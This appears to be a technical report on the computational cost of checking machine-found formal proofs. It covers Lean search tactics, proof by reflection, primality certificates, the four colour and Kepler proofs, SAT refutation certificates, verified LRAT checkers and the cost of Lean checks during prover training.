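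### Replacing a search with its result

The simplest remedy is to write down what the search found. Take this small theorem about lists:

```lean
example (xs : List Nat) : (xs ++ []).length = xs.length := by
  simp
```

If the author replaces `simp` with `simp?`, Lean runs the same search and then suggests `simp only [List.append_nil]`, which lists the one lemma the search used. The new line rewrites the goal with that lemma and doesn't try thousands of others, but it makes the script longer and fails if someone renames the lemma. Mathlib's contributors therefore often leave a plain `simp` at the end of a proof unless it is slow.

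For inequalities, `linear_combination` lets the author state the coefficients, so Lean only has to check the algebra. AlphaProof's proof of a 1996 Putnam problem uses it in several places. An author can also keep `nlinarith` and delete the hints it doesn't need, as in the IMO 1983 example.

Finding a faster script can itself take a lot of checking. Gu and colleagues searched for proofs with fewer heartbeats, sampling 64 candidates per proof in the first round. This reduced the average for MiniF2F from 36,300 to 14,500, in the units they report. If each candidate takes about as long to check as the original, the time saved matches the time spent checking candidates after roughly 107 recompilations, excluding the model's computing. All eight rounds used 2,432 candidates and brought the average down to 10,400, which raises the break-even point to about 3,400 recompilations. That could be worthwhile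 for a library that thousands of people build, but not for a proof that a gate checks once.

Another option is to keep the script and store the search result separately. Rocq's `psatz` tactic, which proves nonlinear inequalities, calls an external solver and caches the answers, so the script can later run on a machine without the solver. The cache is an extra file to distribute, and changing the goal requires a new search. Lean's `bv_decide` can similarly reuse a stored certificate from a SAT solver.

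Lean's compiled files do the same for whole modules, but changing a basic Mathlib module invalidates the compiled files of every module that depends on it, and Lean has to run all those searches again.

Searches can also share some of their work. In a 2026 talk, Lean's developers described SymM, a framework that reuses the data behind `simp` and `grind` across thousands of goals from one program. Velvet, a program verifier written in Lean, had been about three times slower than Dafny, an established verifier outside Lean. After moving to SymM, Velvet was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks, though these results are preliminary.

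### When Mathlib changes

A script that depends on search can stop working even if its theorem and all the lemmas it names stay the same. A plain `simp` uses whatever equations Mathlib currently marks for it. If a newly marked equation leaves the goal in a different form, the next line of the proof may no longer apply.

This had happened to one AlphaProof proof by the week of the paper's publication. According to Wieser (2025) and others in the thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a reader copied the solution to a 2018 Putnam problem into a current version of Lean and got an error at `field_simp`, a tactic for simplifying fractions. Mathlib's developers had substantially changed the tactic since AlphaProof found the proof. One participant suggested a replacement tactic, and Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, pointed to the older version of Lean used in the paper.

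Aryal measured how common such failures are by compiling several collections against one recent version of Mathlib:

| Collection | Theorems that no longer compiled |
|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem, written by people | 4.5% |
| Putnam 2025, by AxiomProver | 11% |
| Sphere packing, by Gauss | 20% |
| IMO 2025, by Aristotle | 67% |

The three AI-written collections lost more than the human one, but they also differ in age and subject, and the IMO collection is very small. Longer proofs were more likely to break. Renamed lemmas and other changes cause failures too, so these figures are an upper limit on the damage from automation.

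When a proof breaks, its owner may have to pay for another search. If an upgrade broke 11% of a collection of Putnam proofs, and finding each broken proof again cost EUREKA's average of 17 cents, the repairs would cost about 1.9 cents for every proof in the collection. That is more than 1,300 times the price of a one-second check at five cents per core-hour. Repairing proofs that took AlphaProof days of computing would cost far more.

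Repairing the old script often takes less effort, because most of it still works. AXLE has a tool that cleans up outdated settings and tries standard tactics on the goals that remain unproved. In an example from Xin and colleagues, the tool fills a gap in a draft proof with one call to `grind`, without using a language model. Repairs like this work best when the missing step is routine.

Someone who only needs to recheck an old result can avoid the problem by keeping the version of Lean and Mathlib the proof was written for, or by keeping the exported term. Later changes to Mathlib cannot break the export because it is self-contained. But a new proof written against current Mathlib can't simply import the old one, so the maintainers of a growing library still have to keep its scripts working.

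## What if the proof is itself a long computation?

A one-line proof can take hours to check if it makes the kernel run a program. If the search produces a short witness that the kernel can test quickly, such as the factors of a large number, finding the proof still takes far more computation than checking it. Without a witness, the kernel has to repeat the search, and it usually runs more slowly than the software that did the original search.

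### Equality by computation

Lean's kernel treats two expressions as equal if computing them gives the same result, a rule known as definitional equality. Grégoire, Théry and Werner show in *A computational approach to Pocklington certificates in type theory* that without this rule, a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 has to reduce the claim to 1 + 3 = 4, then to 0 + 4 = 4 and finally to 4 = 4. Adding 1 to a million this way would take a million steps. With definitional equality, a proof of 4 = 4 counts as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. The kernel does the addition and, as Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof*, leaves no record of it in the proof term. So even the size of the exported term doesn't indicate how much computation a check will need.

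Proof by reflection makes deliberate use of this rule. It has three steps:

1. Write a program that tests whether a statement is true.
2. Prove, once, that the statement holds whenever the program returns "true".
3. For each new case, apply that theorem and let the kernel run the program.

Grégoire and colleagues illustrate the method by proving that 1789 is prime. In Lean, the program could be:

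```lean
def noDivisor (n : Nat) : Nat → Bool
  | 0 => true
  | 1 => true
  | k + 2 => n % (k + 2) != 0 && noDivisor n (k + 1)
```

`noDivisor n k` returns true if no number from 2 to k divides n. For the second step, someone has to prove a theorem, here called `noDivisor_correct`, which states that n is prime if n ≥ 2 and `noDivisor n (n - 1)` returns true. The third step is then one line:

```lean
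theorem prime_1789 : Nat.Prime 1789 :=
  noDivisor_correct 1789 (by decide) (by decide +kernel)
```

The last part makes the kernel run the program, which performs 1,787 divisions. The same proof for the prime 1,234,567,891 is only a few digits longer, but it requires 1.2 billion divisions, about 690,000 times as many.

### Proving primality with a certificate

A better program would stop at the number's square root, since every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. That leaves 41 divisions for 1789. A 60-digit prime can still require about 5 × 10^29, far too many for any computer.

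A certificate avoids most of this work. *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (Wimmer and Noschinski, 2013) formalizes a system that Pratt introduced in 1975. A Pratt certificate for n contains a well-chosen number a, the prime factors of n − 1, and a certificate for each of those factors. Pocklington's older theorem needs only enough of the factors for their product to exceed the square root of n.

For 1789, one factor is enough, because 1788 = 12 × 149 and 149 is greater than √1789, which is about 42. With a = 2, the checker confirms four facts:

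1. Dividing 2^12 by 1789 leaves a remainder of 518.
2. Dividing 518^149 by 1789 leaves a remainder of 1.
3. The numbers 518 − 1 = 517 and 1789 have no common factor.
4. The number 149 is prime.

Suppose q is a prime factor of 1789. The second fact implies that the 149th power of 518 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by q, and the third implies that 518 does not. Since 149 is prime, the powers of 518 modulo q repeat with a period of exactly 149. By Fermat's little theorem, that period divides q − 1, so q is at least 150. But if 1789 were composite, it would have a prime factor no greater than 42, so it must be prime.

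With repeated squaring, the first two facts take 14 multiplications. A similar certificate for 149, based on 148 = 4 × 37, takes nine more, and five divisions show that 37 is prime. Ruling out common factors takes another nine divisions. The total is 37 operations, only four fewer than the 41 divisions of the simpler method.

The saving is enormous for larger numbers. The Lean library PrimeCert includes a certificate for a 60-digit prime. Checking it takes at most about 2,200 multiplications of remainders, even if the checker computes every power separately. PrimeCert's maintainer, Bhavik Mehta, reported in *Discussion* (Spitters, 2025) that an earlier version handled primes of around 50 digits in under a second.

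Finding a certificate is much harder than checking one, because it means factoring n − 1. Grégoire and colleagues' program could find certificates for most primes of fewer than 100 digits. When they tried the 969-digit prime 2^3217 − 1, they could not certify one of the factors they needed, a prime of only 90 digits. They had to look for other factors to replace it.

### Shorter proofs that take as long to check

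Grégoire and colleagues also compared two ways of checking Pocklington certificates in Coq, as Rocq was then called. In the older method, the proof spelled out every deduction. In the newer one, reflection, the kernel did the arithmetic by running a program, which it could either interpret step by step or first compile to bytecode, which runs faster.

| Prime | Proof size, written out | Proof size, reflection | Time, written out | Time, reflection | Time, reflection with bytecode |
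|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,234,567,891 | 94 KB | 0.45 KB | 4.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 1,111,111,111,111,111,111 | 223 KB | 0.66 KB | 17.4 s | 16.7 s | 0.7 s |
| (2^148 + 1)/17, with 44 digits | 1.2 MB | 0.80 KB | 351 s | 338 s | 2.8 s |

For the 44-digit prime, reflection made the proof about 1,500 times smaller but reduced the checking time by only 4%. Bytecode then made the same check 122 times faster without changing the proof.

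For small primes, checking a certificate took longer than finding it. A C program generated certificates for the first 5,000 primes in 0.15 seconds, and Coq took 35.85 seconds to check them, about 240 times as long. Factoring such small numbers is trivial, while Coq stored each number as a list of bits and did not use the processor's built-in arithmetic.

Running a direct calculation is sometimes also quicker than checking a certificate. The Lucas test, which applies to numbers of the form 2^p − 1, repeatedly squares a number and subtracts 2, and needs no factors. For 2^3217 − 1, Coq ran this test in about four hours but took 26 hours to check the Pocklington certificate.

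### The four colour theorem

The best-known proof by reflection is Georges Gonthier's Coq proof that four colours are enough for any flat map. It builds on a 1995 proof by Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, which uses a list of 633 map fragments. If some map needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain one of these fragments. But each fragment is "reducible", meaning that a four-colouring of a smaller map can always be adjusted and extended to cover it. The smallest map needing five colours therefore can't contain any of the fragments.

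Gonthier wrote a program that tests whether a fragment is reducible, and proved the program correct. The proof for each fragment then takes two logical steps. A written-out proof for one of the larger fragments would have to cover more than 20 million cases. Gonthier reports in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that Coq took an hour to check the two-step version.

Coq took three days to check the whole proof, 24 times as long as the three hours the C programs of Robertson and colleagues had needed. Those programs ran on computers from a decade earlier, so the difference would have been greater on equal hardware. Coq's programming language had no arrays, which the C programs relied on for speed. Gonthier partly made up for this with more sophisticated algorithms, which would have been hard to trust without a proof that they were correct.

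Most of the original three hours probably went on testing the fragments, since *The Four-Colour Theorem*, by Robertson and colleagues, reports that a computer can check in a few minutes that one of them must appear. Coq had to repeat those tests in full because Gonthier had no shorter evidence that a fragment is reducible.

Gonthier did not have to repeat the search for the list of fragments. Mathematicians had looked for a suitable set for decades, and he reused the one that Robertson and colleagues had found by systematically exploring variants. The list therefore serves as a witness for the theorem as a whole, even though checking each entry means redoing a computation.

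### The Kepler conjecture

The Flyspeck project produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. The proof depends on three large computations, which differ in how much the search can pass on to the checker. The times come from Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*:

| Computation | What the search supplies | Time to check |
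|---|---|---|
| 43,078 linear programs | Coefficients for combining inequalities | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities, in over 23,000 pieces | A way to divide up each domain | about 5,000 processor-hours |
| A complete list of 18,762 graphs | Only the list | a few hours, as compiled code |

Each linear program is a set of inequalities that the proof assistant must show to have no solution. In an example from the paper, the inequalities are x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5. Multiplying the second by 1.42 and adding it to the first gives 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. Once another program has found the multipliers, the proof assistant only has to multiply and add, and a check takes just over a second on average.

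The nonlinear inequalities involve up to six variables. To show that a function stays below zero, the software calculates an upper bound for it over a box of input values. If the bound is too high, the software usually cuts the box in two and tries again. A fast search runs first and records the cuts, so that the proof assistant, HOL Light, can go directly to the boxes where the check succeeds.

If the search used only halving, the recorded cuts would save only about half of the evaluations by letting HOL Light skip the failed boxes. Each failure turns one box into two, so a search that ends with 1,000 boxes has failed 999 times. HOL Light would still have to calculate a bound for every box in the final set.

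*Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations* (Solovyev and Hales, 2013) reports that the original C++ program needed about nine hours for the inequalities. If the two sets of inequalities were comparable, HOL Light took more than 500 times as long. At five cents per core-hour, the formal check would cost $250 and the original 45 cents. A second formal check on other machines took 9,370 processor-hours. Much of the slowdown comes from HOL Light's design. Its kernel does not allow reflection, so every arithmetic result has to be a theorem.

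The graphs describe the possible counterexamples, so the proof fails if the list misses one. To check the list, Isabelle repeats the entire search. A proof in Isabelle shows that a program generates every relevant graph, and Isabelle then runs that program, which goes through about two billion graphs. To finish in a few hours, Isabelle translates the program into another language, ML, runs it there and accepts the result.

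Repeating the search still had some value because the formalization exposed a bug in the original Java program. The bug had not affected the original proof, but it had caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs.

The rest of the argument needs far less computing than the inequalities. HOL Light can run the scripts for that part in about five hours, or replay a recording of the individual steps in 40 minutes.

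### Lean's options and what each one trusts

Lean also lets users choose between computing in the kernel and running compiled code. Its `decide` tactic proves a statement by evaluating a program that determines whether it is true. The Lean Language Reference describes three modes:

| Mode | Where Lean runs the program | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| `decide` | In the elaborator, then again in the kernel | The kernel |
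| `decide +kernel` | In the kernel, once | The kernel |
| `decide +native`, or `native_decide` | As compiled code | The kernel, the compiler and any substitute code for library functions |

The five slow modules in the Riemann hypothesis proof used `decide +kernel`.

Even the first two modes rely on some fast outside code. In *Primality proofs for primes related to EC crytography* (Butterley, 2025), a project verifying cryptographic software needed a proof that 2^255 − 19 is prime. Mehta had already proved it with the kernel alone, but explained that the kernel uses GMP, a standard arithmetic library, for whole numbers above 2^64. Another participant, Henrik Böving, added that every kernel proof that computes with concrete whole numbers depends on unverified C++ code. This code is faster than the lists of bits that Coq used, but it makes Lean's trusted core larger.

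Compiled code can be much faster still, according to The Lean Language Reference. The gain from compiling can vary widely with the calculation. In the Coq timings, bytecode made checks three to 122 times faster.

The compiled mode can prove a false statement if the compiled program and the kernel would give different answers. A compiler bug could cause this, as could a faster substitute for a library function that behaves differently from the original. Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`, as a user notes in *About native_decide* (Moreira-Rosa, 2025). Caution matters more for a gate, because a prover that makes thousands of attempts might find such a discrepancy by accident.

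Lean's developers changed how this mode works in 2026. Previously, the kernel called the compiled code itself, so independent checkers could not check such proofs without access to Lean's compiler. The tactic now runs the program during elaboration and records the answer as an axiom with its own name, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Heads up*.

Replaying such a proof can be very fast, because the kernel accepts the axiom without running the program. Anyone who wants to confirm the answer has to build the proof from source and trust the compiler, or do the calculation another way. A strict check that permits only Lean's three standard axioms rejects the proof.

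### Which searches leave a short witness?

When a claim says that something exists, the thing itself is often a natural witness. Claims that something does not exist are harder, but some of them also have short witnesses. A prime number has no divisors other than 1 and itself, and Pratt's certificates prove this without trying every possible divisor, which is why primality testing is in NP. Similarly, the coefficients in Flyspeck show that a linear program has no solution.

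Neither Gonthier nor the Flyspeck team had anything similar for the map fragments or the list of graphs. Without it, the kernel has to go through essentially the same cases as the original search. The time a check takes then depends on how fast the kernel runs compared with ordinary software, and in the examples above it was at least 24 times slower.

A prover that uses reflection also has to write the program and prove it correct, which can take much longer than running it. Gonthier spent a few months working part-time on the program that tests map fragments. But this work is needed only once. If a gate uses the same verified program for thousands of cases, the time spent finding the proof becomes negligible per case, and nearly all the remaining time goes to running the program.

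Some searches fall between these extremes because they leave a witness almost as large as the search itself. SAT solvers often produce witnesses this large when they show that a logical formula has no solution.

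## What does it cost to check terabytes of SAT solver output?

Checking the largest refutations from SAT solvers has taken between about half and almost seven times as much computing as finding them. The ratio has fallen because newer solvers record more of what a checker needs, but checking still often takes a large fraction of the solving time.

A SAT solver looks for values of true and false that satisfy a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, and in each clause at least one of several conditions must hold. If the solver finds such values, anyone can test them quickly. If it reports that none exist, there is no equally simple test, and the answer could be wrong because solvers have bugs. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) notes that the SAT Competition, where developers compare their solvers, has required certificates for these negative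 answers since 2013.

### A refutation in two steps

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a formula with two variables and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Any choice of values violates one of the clauses. Solvers write x as 1, y as 2 and "not" as a minus sign, and end each clause with a zero. This is a refutation in the two most common formats, with one deletion added:

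| Step | DRAT | LRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Add the clause "x" | `1 0` | `5 1 0 1 2 0` |
| Delete clause 1 | `d 1 2 0` | `5 d 1 0` |
| Add the empty clause | `0` | `6 0 5 3 4 0` |

To check the first line, a DRAT checker has to confirm that x must be true. It sets x to false and looks for a clause with only one way left to be satisfied. Clause 1 now requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 fail, so x must be true. Following forced values in this way is called unit propagation.

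The deletion leaves the checker fewer clauses to look through later. The last line adds a clause with no conditions, which nothing can satisfy. To confirm it, the checker starts from x, gets y from clause 3 and finds that clause 4 fails, so the formula has no solution.

LRAT numbers the clauses and adds hints. The line `5 1 0 1 2 0` introduces clause 5, "x", and lists clauses 1 and 2 as the ones to use, in that order, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

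Both formats also allow RAT steps, which add a clause that doesn't follow from the formula but can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. These steps are useful for removing symmetries. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) studied ways of dividing numbers into two parts. Swapping the parts turns any solution into another, so the researchers could assign the number 2,520 to one part without affecting whether a solution exists. To check a RAT step, a checker must consider every clause that contains the opposite of a chosen condition. LRAT, introduced in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), lists those clauses too, as negative hints.

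Hints make a certificate more than twice as large. In the biggest example, a proof about Schur numbers, they increased the compressed size from 0.88 to 2.18 petabytes. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) reports that a program took 20.5 CPU-years to compute the hints, and a formally verified checker then took 15.6 CPU-years to check the result. Anyone who receives the LRAT file already has the hints and can skip the first step, which took 57% of the total CPU time.

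### Three very large proofs

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether the whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Such a division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Schur number five is 160, the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that no a, b and c with a + b = c all share a colour. The empty hexagon theorem is that any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside.

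All three proofs use a method known as cube-and-conquer. One program splits the problem into many cases, or cubes, by fixing the values of some variables, and a SAT solver refutes each case separately. The table gives times in CPU-years:

| Proof | Cases | Solving | Certificate | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | 1 million | 4.0 | almost 200 TB, DRAT | 1.8 |
| Pythagorean triples, repeated for a verified check | 1 million | 1.4 | 389 TB, with hints | 2.4 to add hints, 7.1 to check |
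| Schur number five | 10.3 million | 14 | 2.18 PB, compressed LRAT | 20.5 to add hints, 15.6 to check |
| Empty hexagon | 312,418 | 2.0, including checking | 180 TB, LRAT | no separate figure |

The second row comes from *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), which used GRIT, a predecessor of LRAT. Its solving time is shorter, probably because the published splits could be reused. The last row comes from *Happy Ending* (Heule and Scheucher, 2024).

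At five cents per CPU-hour, solving Schur number five would cost about $6,000 and checking it about $16,000. Few recipients could obtain the 2.18-petabyte certificate, which would take five and a half years to download at 100 megabits per second.

### Why such a simple check takes so long

A SAT solver guesses values and follows the consequences by unit propagation until a clause fails. It then learns a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses that caused the failure, and tries again. The certificate is essentially the list of learned clauses, and the checker has to repeat some propagation for each one.

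For Schur number five, the solver learned 11 trillion clauses in the cases it solved. Per clause, solving took about 31 microseconds on average, finding the hints took 59, and the verified check took 45. Each step is trivial to check, and the checker can be small enough to prove correct. But it still has to go through the whole list of clauses, and nobody knows a much shorter list.

The checker does avoid some of the solver's work, mainly choosing how to split the problem. Splitting took 21,900 of the 35,000 CPU-hours for the Pythagorean triples, while a checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility. Without the splitting, an average case took 48 seconds to solve and 61 seconds to check. So the checking time in the table's first row looks short mostly because splitting took so long.

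The solving times also leave out a lot of experimentation. Heule and colleagues expected the whole computation to take 300,000 CPU-hours with their solver's standard splitting rules, and tuning the rules by hand brought that down to 35,000. Heule and Scheucher found a better way to express the hexagon problem as a formula, which cut the time for a sample case from 243 seconds to 39 and the number of failed guesses from 1.08 million to 0.23 million. Each failed guess normally adds a clause to the certificate, so the new formula should also have made the check several times shorter.

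A clever formula is harder to trust, though, and a SAT certificate doesn't show that the formula correctly represents the theorem. The program that generated the Pythagorean formula was only 19 lines long, but the hexagon formula relies on geometric shortcuts. Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues proved these shortcuts correct in Lean in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024).

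### Splitting, trimming and streaming

Because the cases are independent, many machines can solve or check them at once. Heule ran 2,400 copies of the solver in parallel and finished the solving in under three days. Checking that the cases cover everything usually adds little time, and took 12 minutes for the Pythagorean triples. Splitting can also reduce the total solving time. For a smaller problem about hexagons, Heule and Scheucher expected an undivided run to take about 1,000 CPU-hours. Dividing it into 7,393 cases reduced the total to 231 CPU-hours, but dividing it into 312,418 cases took 607.

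Trimming reduces the work of checking. The program drat-trim can work backwards from the empty clause, checking only the clauses that the refutation depends on. It drops the other learned clauses and can write the rest with hints for a verified checker. But it can't start until the certificate is complete, and on the Pythagorean triples problem it used up to 1.59 GB of memory per case, compared with 67 MB for the verified checker that read its output.

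The certificates are also hard to store. Compression shrank the Pythagorean proof from almost 200 terabytes to 14, which was still too much to share, so Heule and colleagues published 68 GB of data describing how they had split the problem. Anyone could use this data to regenerate the certificates in about 13,000 CPU-hours and check them in another 16,000. Szeider (2026) notes in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* that the link to the archive had stopped working by August 2026.

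Heule and Scheucher avoided storing the solver's output. A solver already has a record of which clauses it used to learn a new one, so it can write the hints itself. CaDiCaL, a leading solver, has done so since version 1.7.0. They sent CaDiCaL's output directly to a verified checker, cake_lpr, running on another processor core. The checker finished as soon as the solver did.

This removes the step that took 20.5 CPU-years for Schur number five. But no certificate remains after the run, so a sceptic has to solve the problem again. Subercaseaux and colleagues did this for their Lean version, and the run took 25,876.5 CPU-hours on different hardware.

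### Faster verified checkers

Szeider compared several LRAT checkers on the same machine. The times below are processor times for two certificates from Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that no colouring can avoid:

| Checker | 276 MB certificate | 58.7 GB certificate | Memory for the larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa, verified in Isabelle | 0.7 s | not reported | not reported |
| lrat-check, unverified | 2.8 s | 10.5 min | 0.6 GB |
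| cake_lpr, verified down to machine code | 8.3 s | 43 min | 12.9 GB |
| lrat-catcher, verified in Lean | 13.1 s | 52 min | 4.9 GB |

CaDiCaL took 294 minutes to produce the larger certificate, so the checks took between 4% and 18% as long as the solving. That is a far lower ratio than for Schur number five, although the problems and machines also differ.

A verified checker can now be as fast as an unverified one. Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write an LRAT checker in Rust and prove it correct. On 65 certificates of up to 4.6 GB, the new checker matched lrat-trim, a fast unverified checker, when both used a single thread. On the smaller certificates, it was about eight times faster than cake_lpr. These timings come from a laptop that was also doing other work. The new checker's correctness depends on the ordinary Rust compiler, whereas the proof for cake_lpr covers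 the compiled program.

With eight threads, Philipp's checker took 38% of lrat-trim's time. It can divide up a single certificate because the hints let a thread check clause 900 on the assumption that the first 899 are correct, while other threads are still checking those. If every clause passes on that assumption, the whole refutation is valid. Certificates with RAT steps don't allow this shortcut, so the checker goes through them in sequence.

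Formal verification matters here. Philipp found errors in three proof checkers, including drat-trim, that could let them accept an invalid proof. The new checker also had a weakness at first, because its correctness proof covered the checking but not the code that reported the outcome. In a test, a deliberately altered version printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp then extended the proof to cover that code.

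The same method works for program verification, where the formulas also involve arithmetic and data structures. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, passes such formulas to the solver z3 and normally accepts its answers without checking them. Philipp modified z3 to write certificates and checked all 3,726 answers for 20 pieces of software. The checking took 22 minutes, including a check of the last stage of Verus's translation, while Verus's own run took 23 minutes. For one program, checking took seven times as long as the original verification.

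### Turning a certificate into a Lean theorem

An external checker reports only whether the certificate is valid. To use the result in a larger Lean proof, someone has to turn it into a theorem. The most cautious method is Mathlib's FromLRAT module, which translates every step into part of a proof term for the kernel to check. The term grows with the certificate, and in Szeider's tests this method ran out of memory on a certificate of only 63 MB.

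Lean's `bv_decide` tactic uses reflection instead. It proves statements about fixed-width integers, the kind that processors use, by turning them into a SAT formula and running a solver during elaboration. A checker that Lean's developers have proved correct then verifies the solver's LRAT certificate. The checker runs as compiled code, so users must trust Lean's compiler, as they must with `native_decide`.

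Szeider measured that checker on certificates produced outside Lean. With the whole 276 MB certificate in memory, the checker took 24.6 seconds of processor time and used 4.4 GB of memory. That is about 16 GB of memory per gigabyte of certificate, so a 64 GB machine would reach its limit with a certificate of around 4 GB.

Lrat-catcher, Szeider's own tool, lets the same checker read a certificate in blocks while the solver is still running. It can also discard the empty slots left by deleted clauses. On a 491 GB certificate, this reduced peak memory from 23 GB to 3.7 GB but took 45% more processor time. Szeider also damaged certificates and stored data in 13 different ways, and Lean did not produce a theorem in any of these cases.

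Szeider used the tool to prove five results in Lean, including the step from each theorem to its formula:

| Result | Certificates | Solving, CPU-hours | Import into Lean, CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey number R(4,4) = 18 | 85.5 GB | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Placements of queens that attack a whole 19 × 19 board | 566 GB | 34 | 22 |
| Keller graph in dimension 7 | 773 GB | 51 | 199 |
| Van der Waerden number w(2;3,17) = 279 | 2.78 TB | 224 | 111 |
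| Van der Waerden number w(2;3,18) = 312 | 25.9 TB | 4,045 | 1,087 |

In four of the five cases, importing the certificates took between a quarter and two thirds as much computing as solving. The Keller graph is the exception because it depends on a long series of symmetry-breaking steps, which took 180 of the 199 hours. Lean also adds considerable overhead. The imports took around 140 seconds per gigabyte, while the checker alone took about 53.

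An attempt to import the empty hexagon proof into Lean shows the risk of keeping no certificates. Szeider solved the problem again and streamed 174 terabytes through Lean, and every check passed. Lean recorded each successful run as an axiom, but in that version of the tool, all the axioms referred to the same input stream. One stream can't contain the refutations of different cases, so the axioms contradict one another, and Szeider does not claim to have proved the theorem in Lean. The tool now gives each import its own stream, but without saved certificates, applying the fix to the hexagon proof would mean solving the whole problem a fourth time.

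### Shorter certificates through arithmetic

Some certificates are long only because clauses are poorly suited to counting. The 63 MB certificate that FromLRAT failed on proves just that ten pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are nine holes. With inequalities, the proof is short. Each pigeon is in at least one hole, so there are at least ten placements, but each hole contains at most one pigeon, so there are at most nine.

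Pseudo-Boolean solvers reason with inequalities such as 3x + 5y ≥ 4, where each variable is 0 or 1. They can add these constraints, multiply them, or divide them and round up. VeriPB is a certificate format for such steps. *PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) describes a tool that brings VeriPB certificates into Lean, either as explicit proof terms or by reflection with compiled code.

The main tests concern Paley graphs, networks defined by the square numbers modulo a prime p. The solver has to show that no set of more than a certain number of points is free of connections:

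| p | Lines in certificate | Solving | Check with proof terms | Check by reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 35 | 0.06 s | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |
| 29 | 233 | 0.05 s | 19.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 37 | 554 | 0.1 s | over 60 s | 1.3 s |
| 53 | 1,848 | 0.4 s | over 60 s | 3.5 s |
| 101 | 62,924 | 29 s | over 60 s | 200 s |

Proof terms reach the one-minute limit at a certificate of 554 lines. Reflection can check certificates more than a hundred times as long, but from p = 53 upwards it still takes five to eight times as long as the solver. A shorter certificate can still be slow to check, because each line can require much more work than a line of LRAT. According to Szeider, the compiled checker seems to take most of the time, while the kernel only checks one application of the checker's correctness theorem. A faster checker could therefore narrow the gap without changes to the certificates or the kernel.

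## Does checking hold back the training of provers?

Checking can slow training a great deal, even though each check takes little computation. In the case with the most detailed measurements, Lean's checks took up 40% of the training time while the AI chips sat idle.

Provers such as AlphaProof learn from their own attempts by reinforcement learning. In each training step, the model writes several candidate proofs for each of many problems, Lean checks them, and the training software adjusts the model to make proofs like the accepted ones more likely. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares the candidates for the same problem. If Lean accepts three of eight candidates, the adjustment favours those three over the other five. If Lean accepts all eight or none of them, the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem.

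The method therefore needs wrong candidates as well as right ones, and Lean has to check them all before the model can learn from the step. A search for a single proof can stop at the first success.

### One training step in detail

Milikic, Bamas and colleagues measured these steps at EPFL, a Swiss university (*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, 2026). They trained a prover with eight billion parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At each step, the model wrote eight candidates for each of 128 problems, or 1,024 in all. A pool of 64 Lean workers then checked them, each taking one proof at a time, with a limit of 60 seconds per proof. Lean accepted about 61% of a sample of 24,576 candidates. The share can be far lower on harder problems. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, 9% of the candidates from three public provers were valid.

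A step took about 1,050 seconds, including 420 for checking. The next table divides the time among the 1,024 candidates. The prices are based on $2 an hour for an H100 and, as before, five cents an hour for a processor core.

| Part of the step | Elapsed time | Hardware time per candidate | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing candidates and updating the model | 630 s | 4.9 GPU-seconds | 0.27 cents |
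| Checking with Lean | 420 s | up to 26 core-seconds | 0.04 cents |
| GPUs waiting for the checks | the same 420 s | 3.3 GPU-seconds | 0.18 cents |

The large ratios in earlier sections compare one final check with a whole search, but training calls for comparing one attempt with one check. Here, a candidate took about five seconds of GPU time to write and learn from, and up to 26 seconds of CPU time to check. The check still cost about a seventh as much, because CPUs are much cheaper. But the GPUs sat idle during checking, and that idle time cost about five times as much as the checks.

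Adding processors may not shorten the wait much. In a separate test, going from 32 workers to 64 increased the number of checks per second by only 15%, and going to 96 added less than 1%. Milikic and colleagues suggest that the slowest checks determined how long each batch took. If 1,023 checks finish in a second and the last one takes a minute, the whole step is delayed by a minute. If 640 cores could finish in a tenth of the time that 64 needed, the checks would cost the same and the GPUs would be idle for only 42 seconds.

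Slow checks used most of the checking time. When the team lowered the time limit per proof from 60 seconds to 13, checking time fell from 420 seconds per step to 90. But one slow proof, stopped at 60 seconds, can't explain a seven-minute wait, so the way the software grouped the checks, or competition for memory, may also have contributed.

### How many processors do other teams use?

The 64-worker pool was the largest that Milikic and colleagues could readily get on a shared university cluster. Companies have used far more:

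| Prover | Processor cores running Lean | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EPFL's prover | 64 | training |
| Kimina-Prover | 640 | training |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | thousands | tree search |
| Harmonic's system | nearly 500,000 | olympiad problems |

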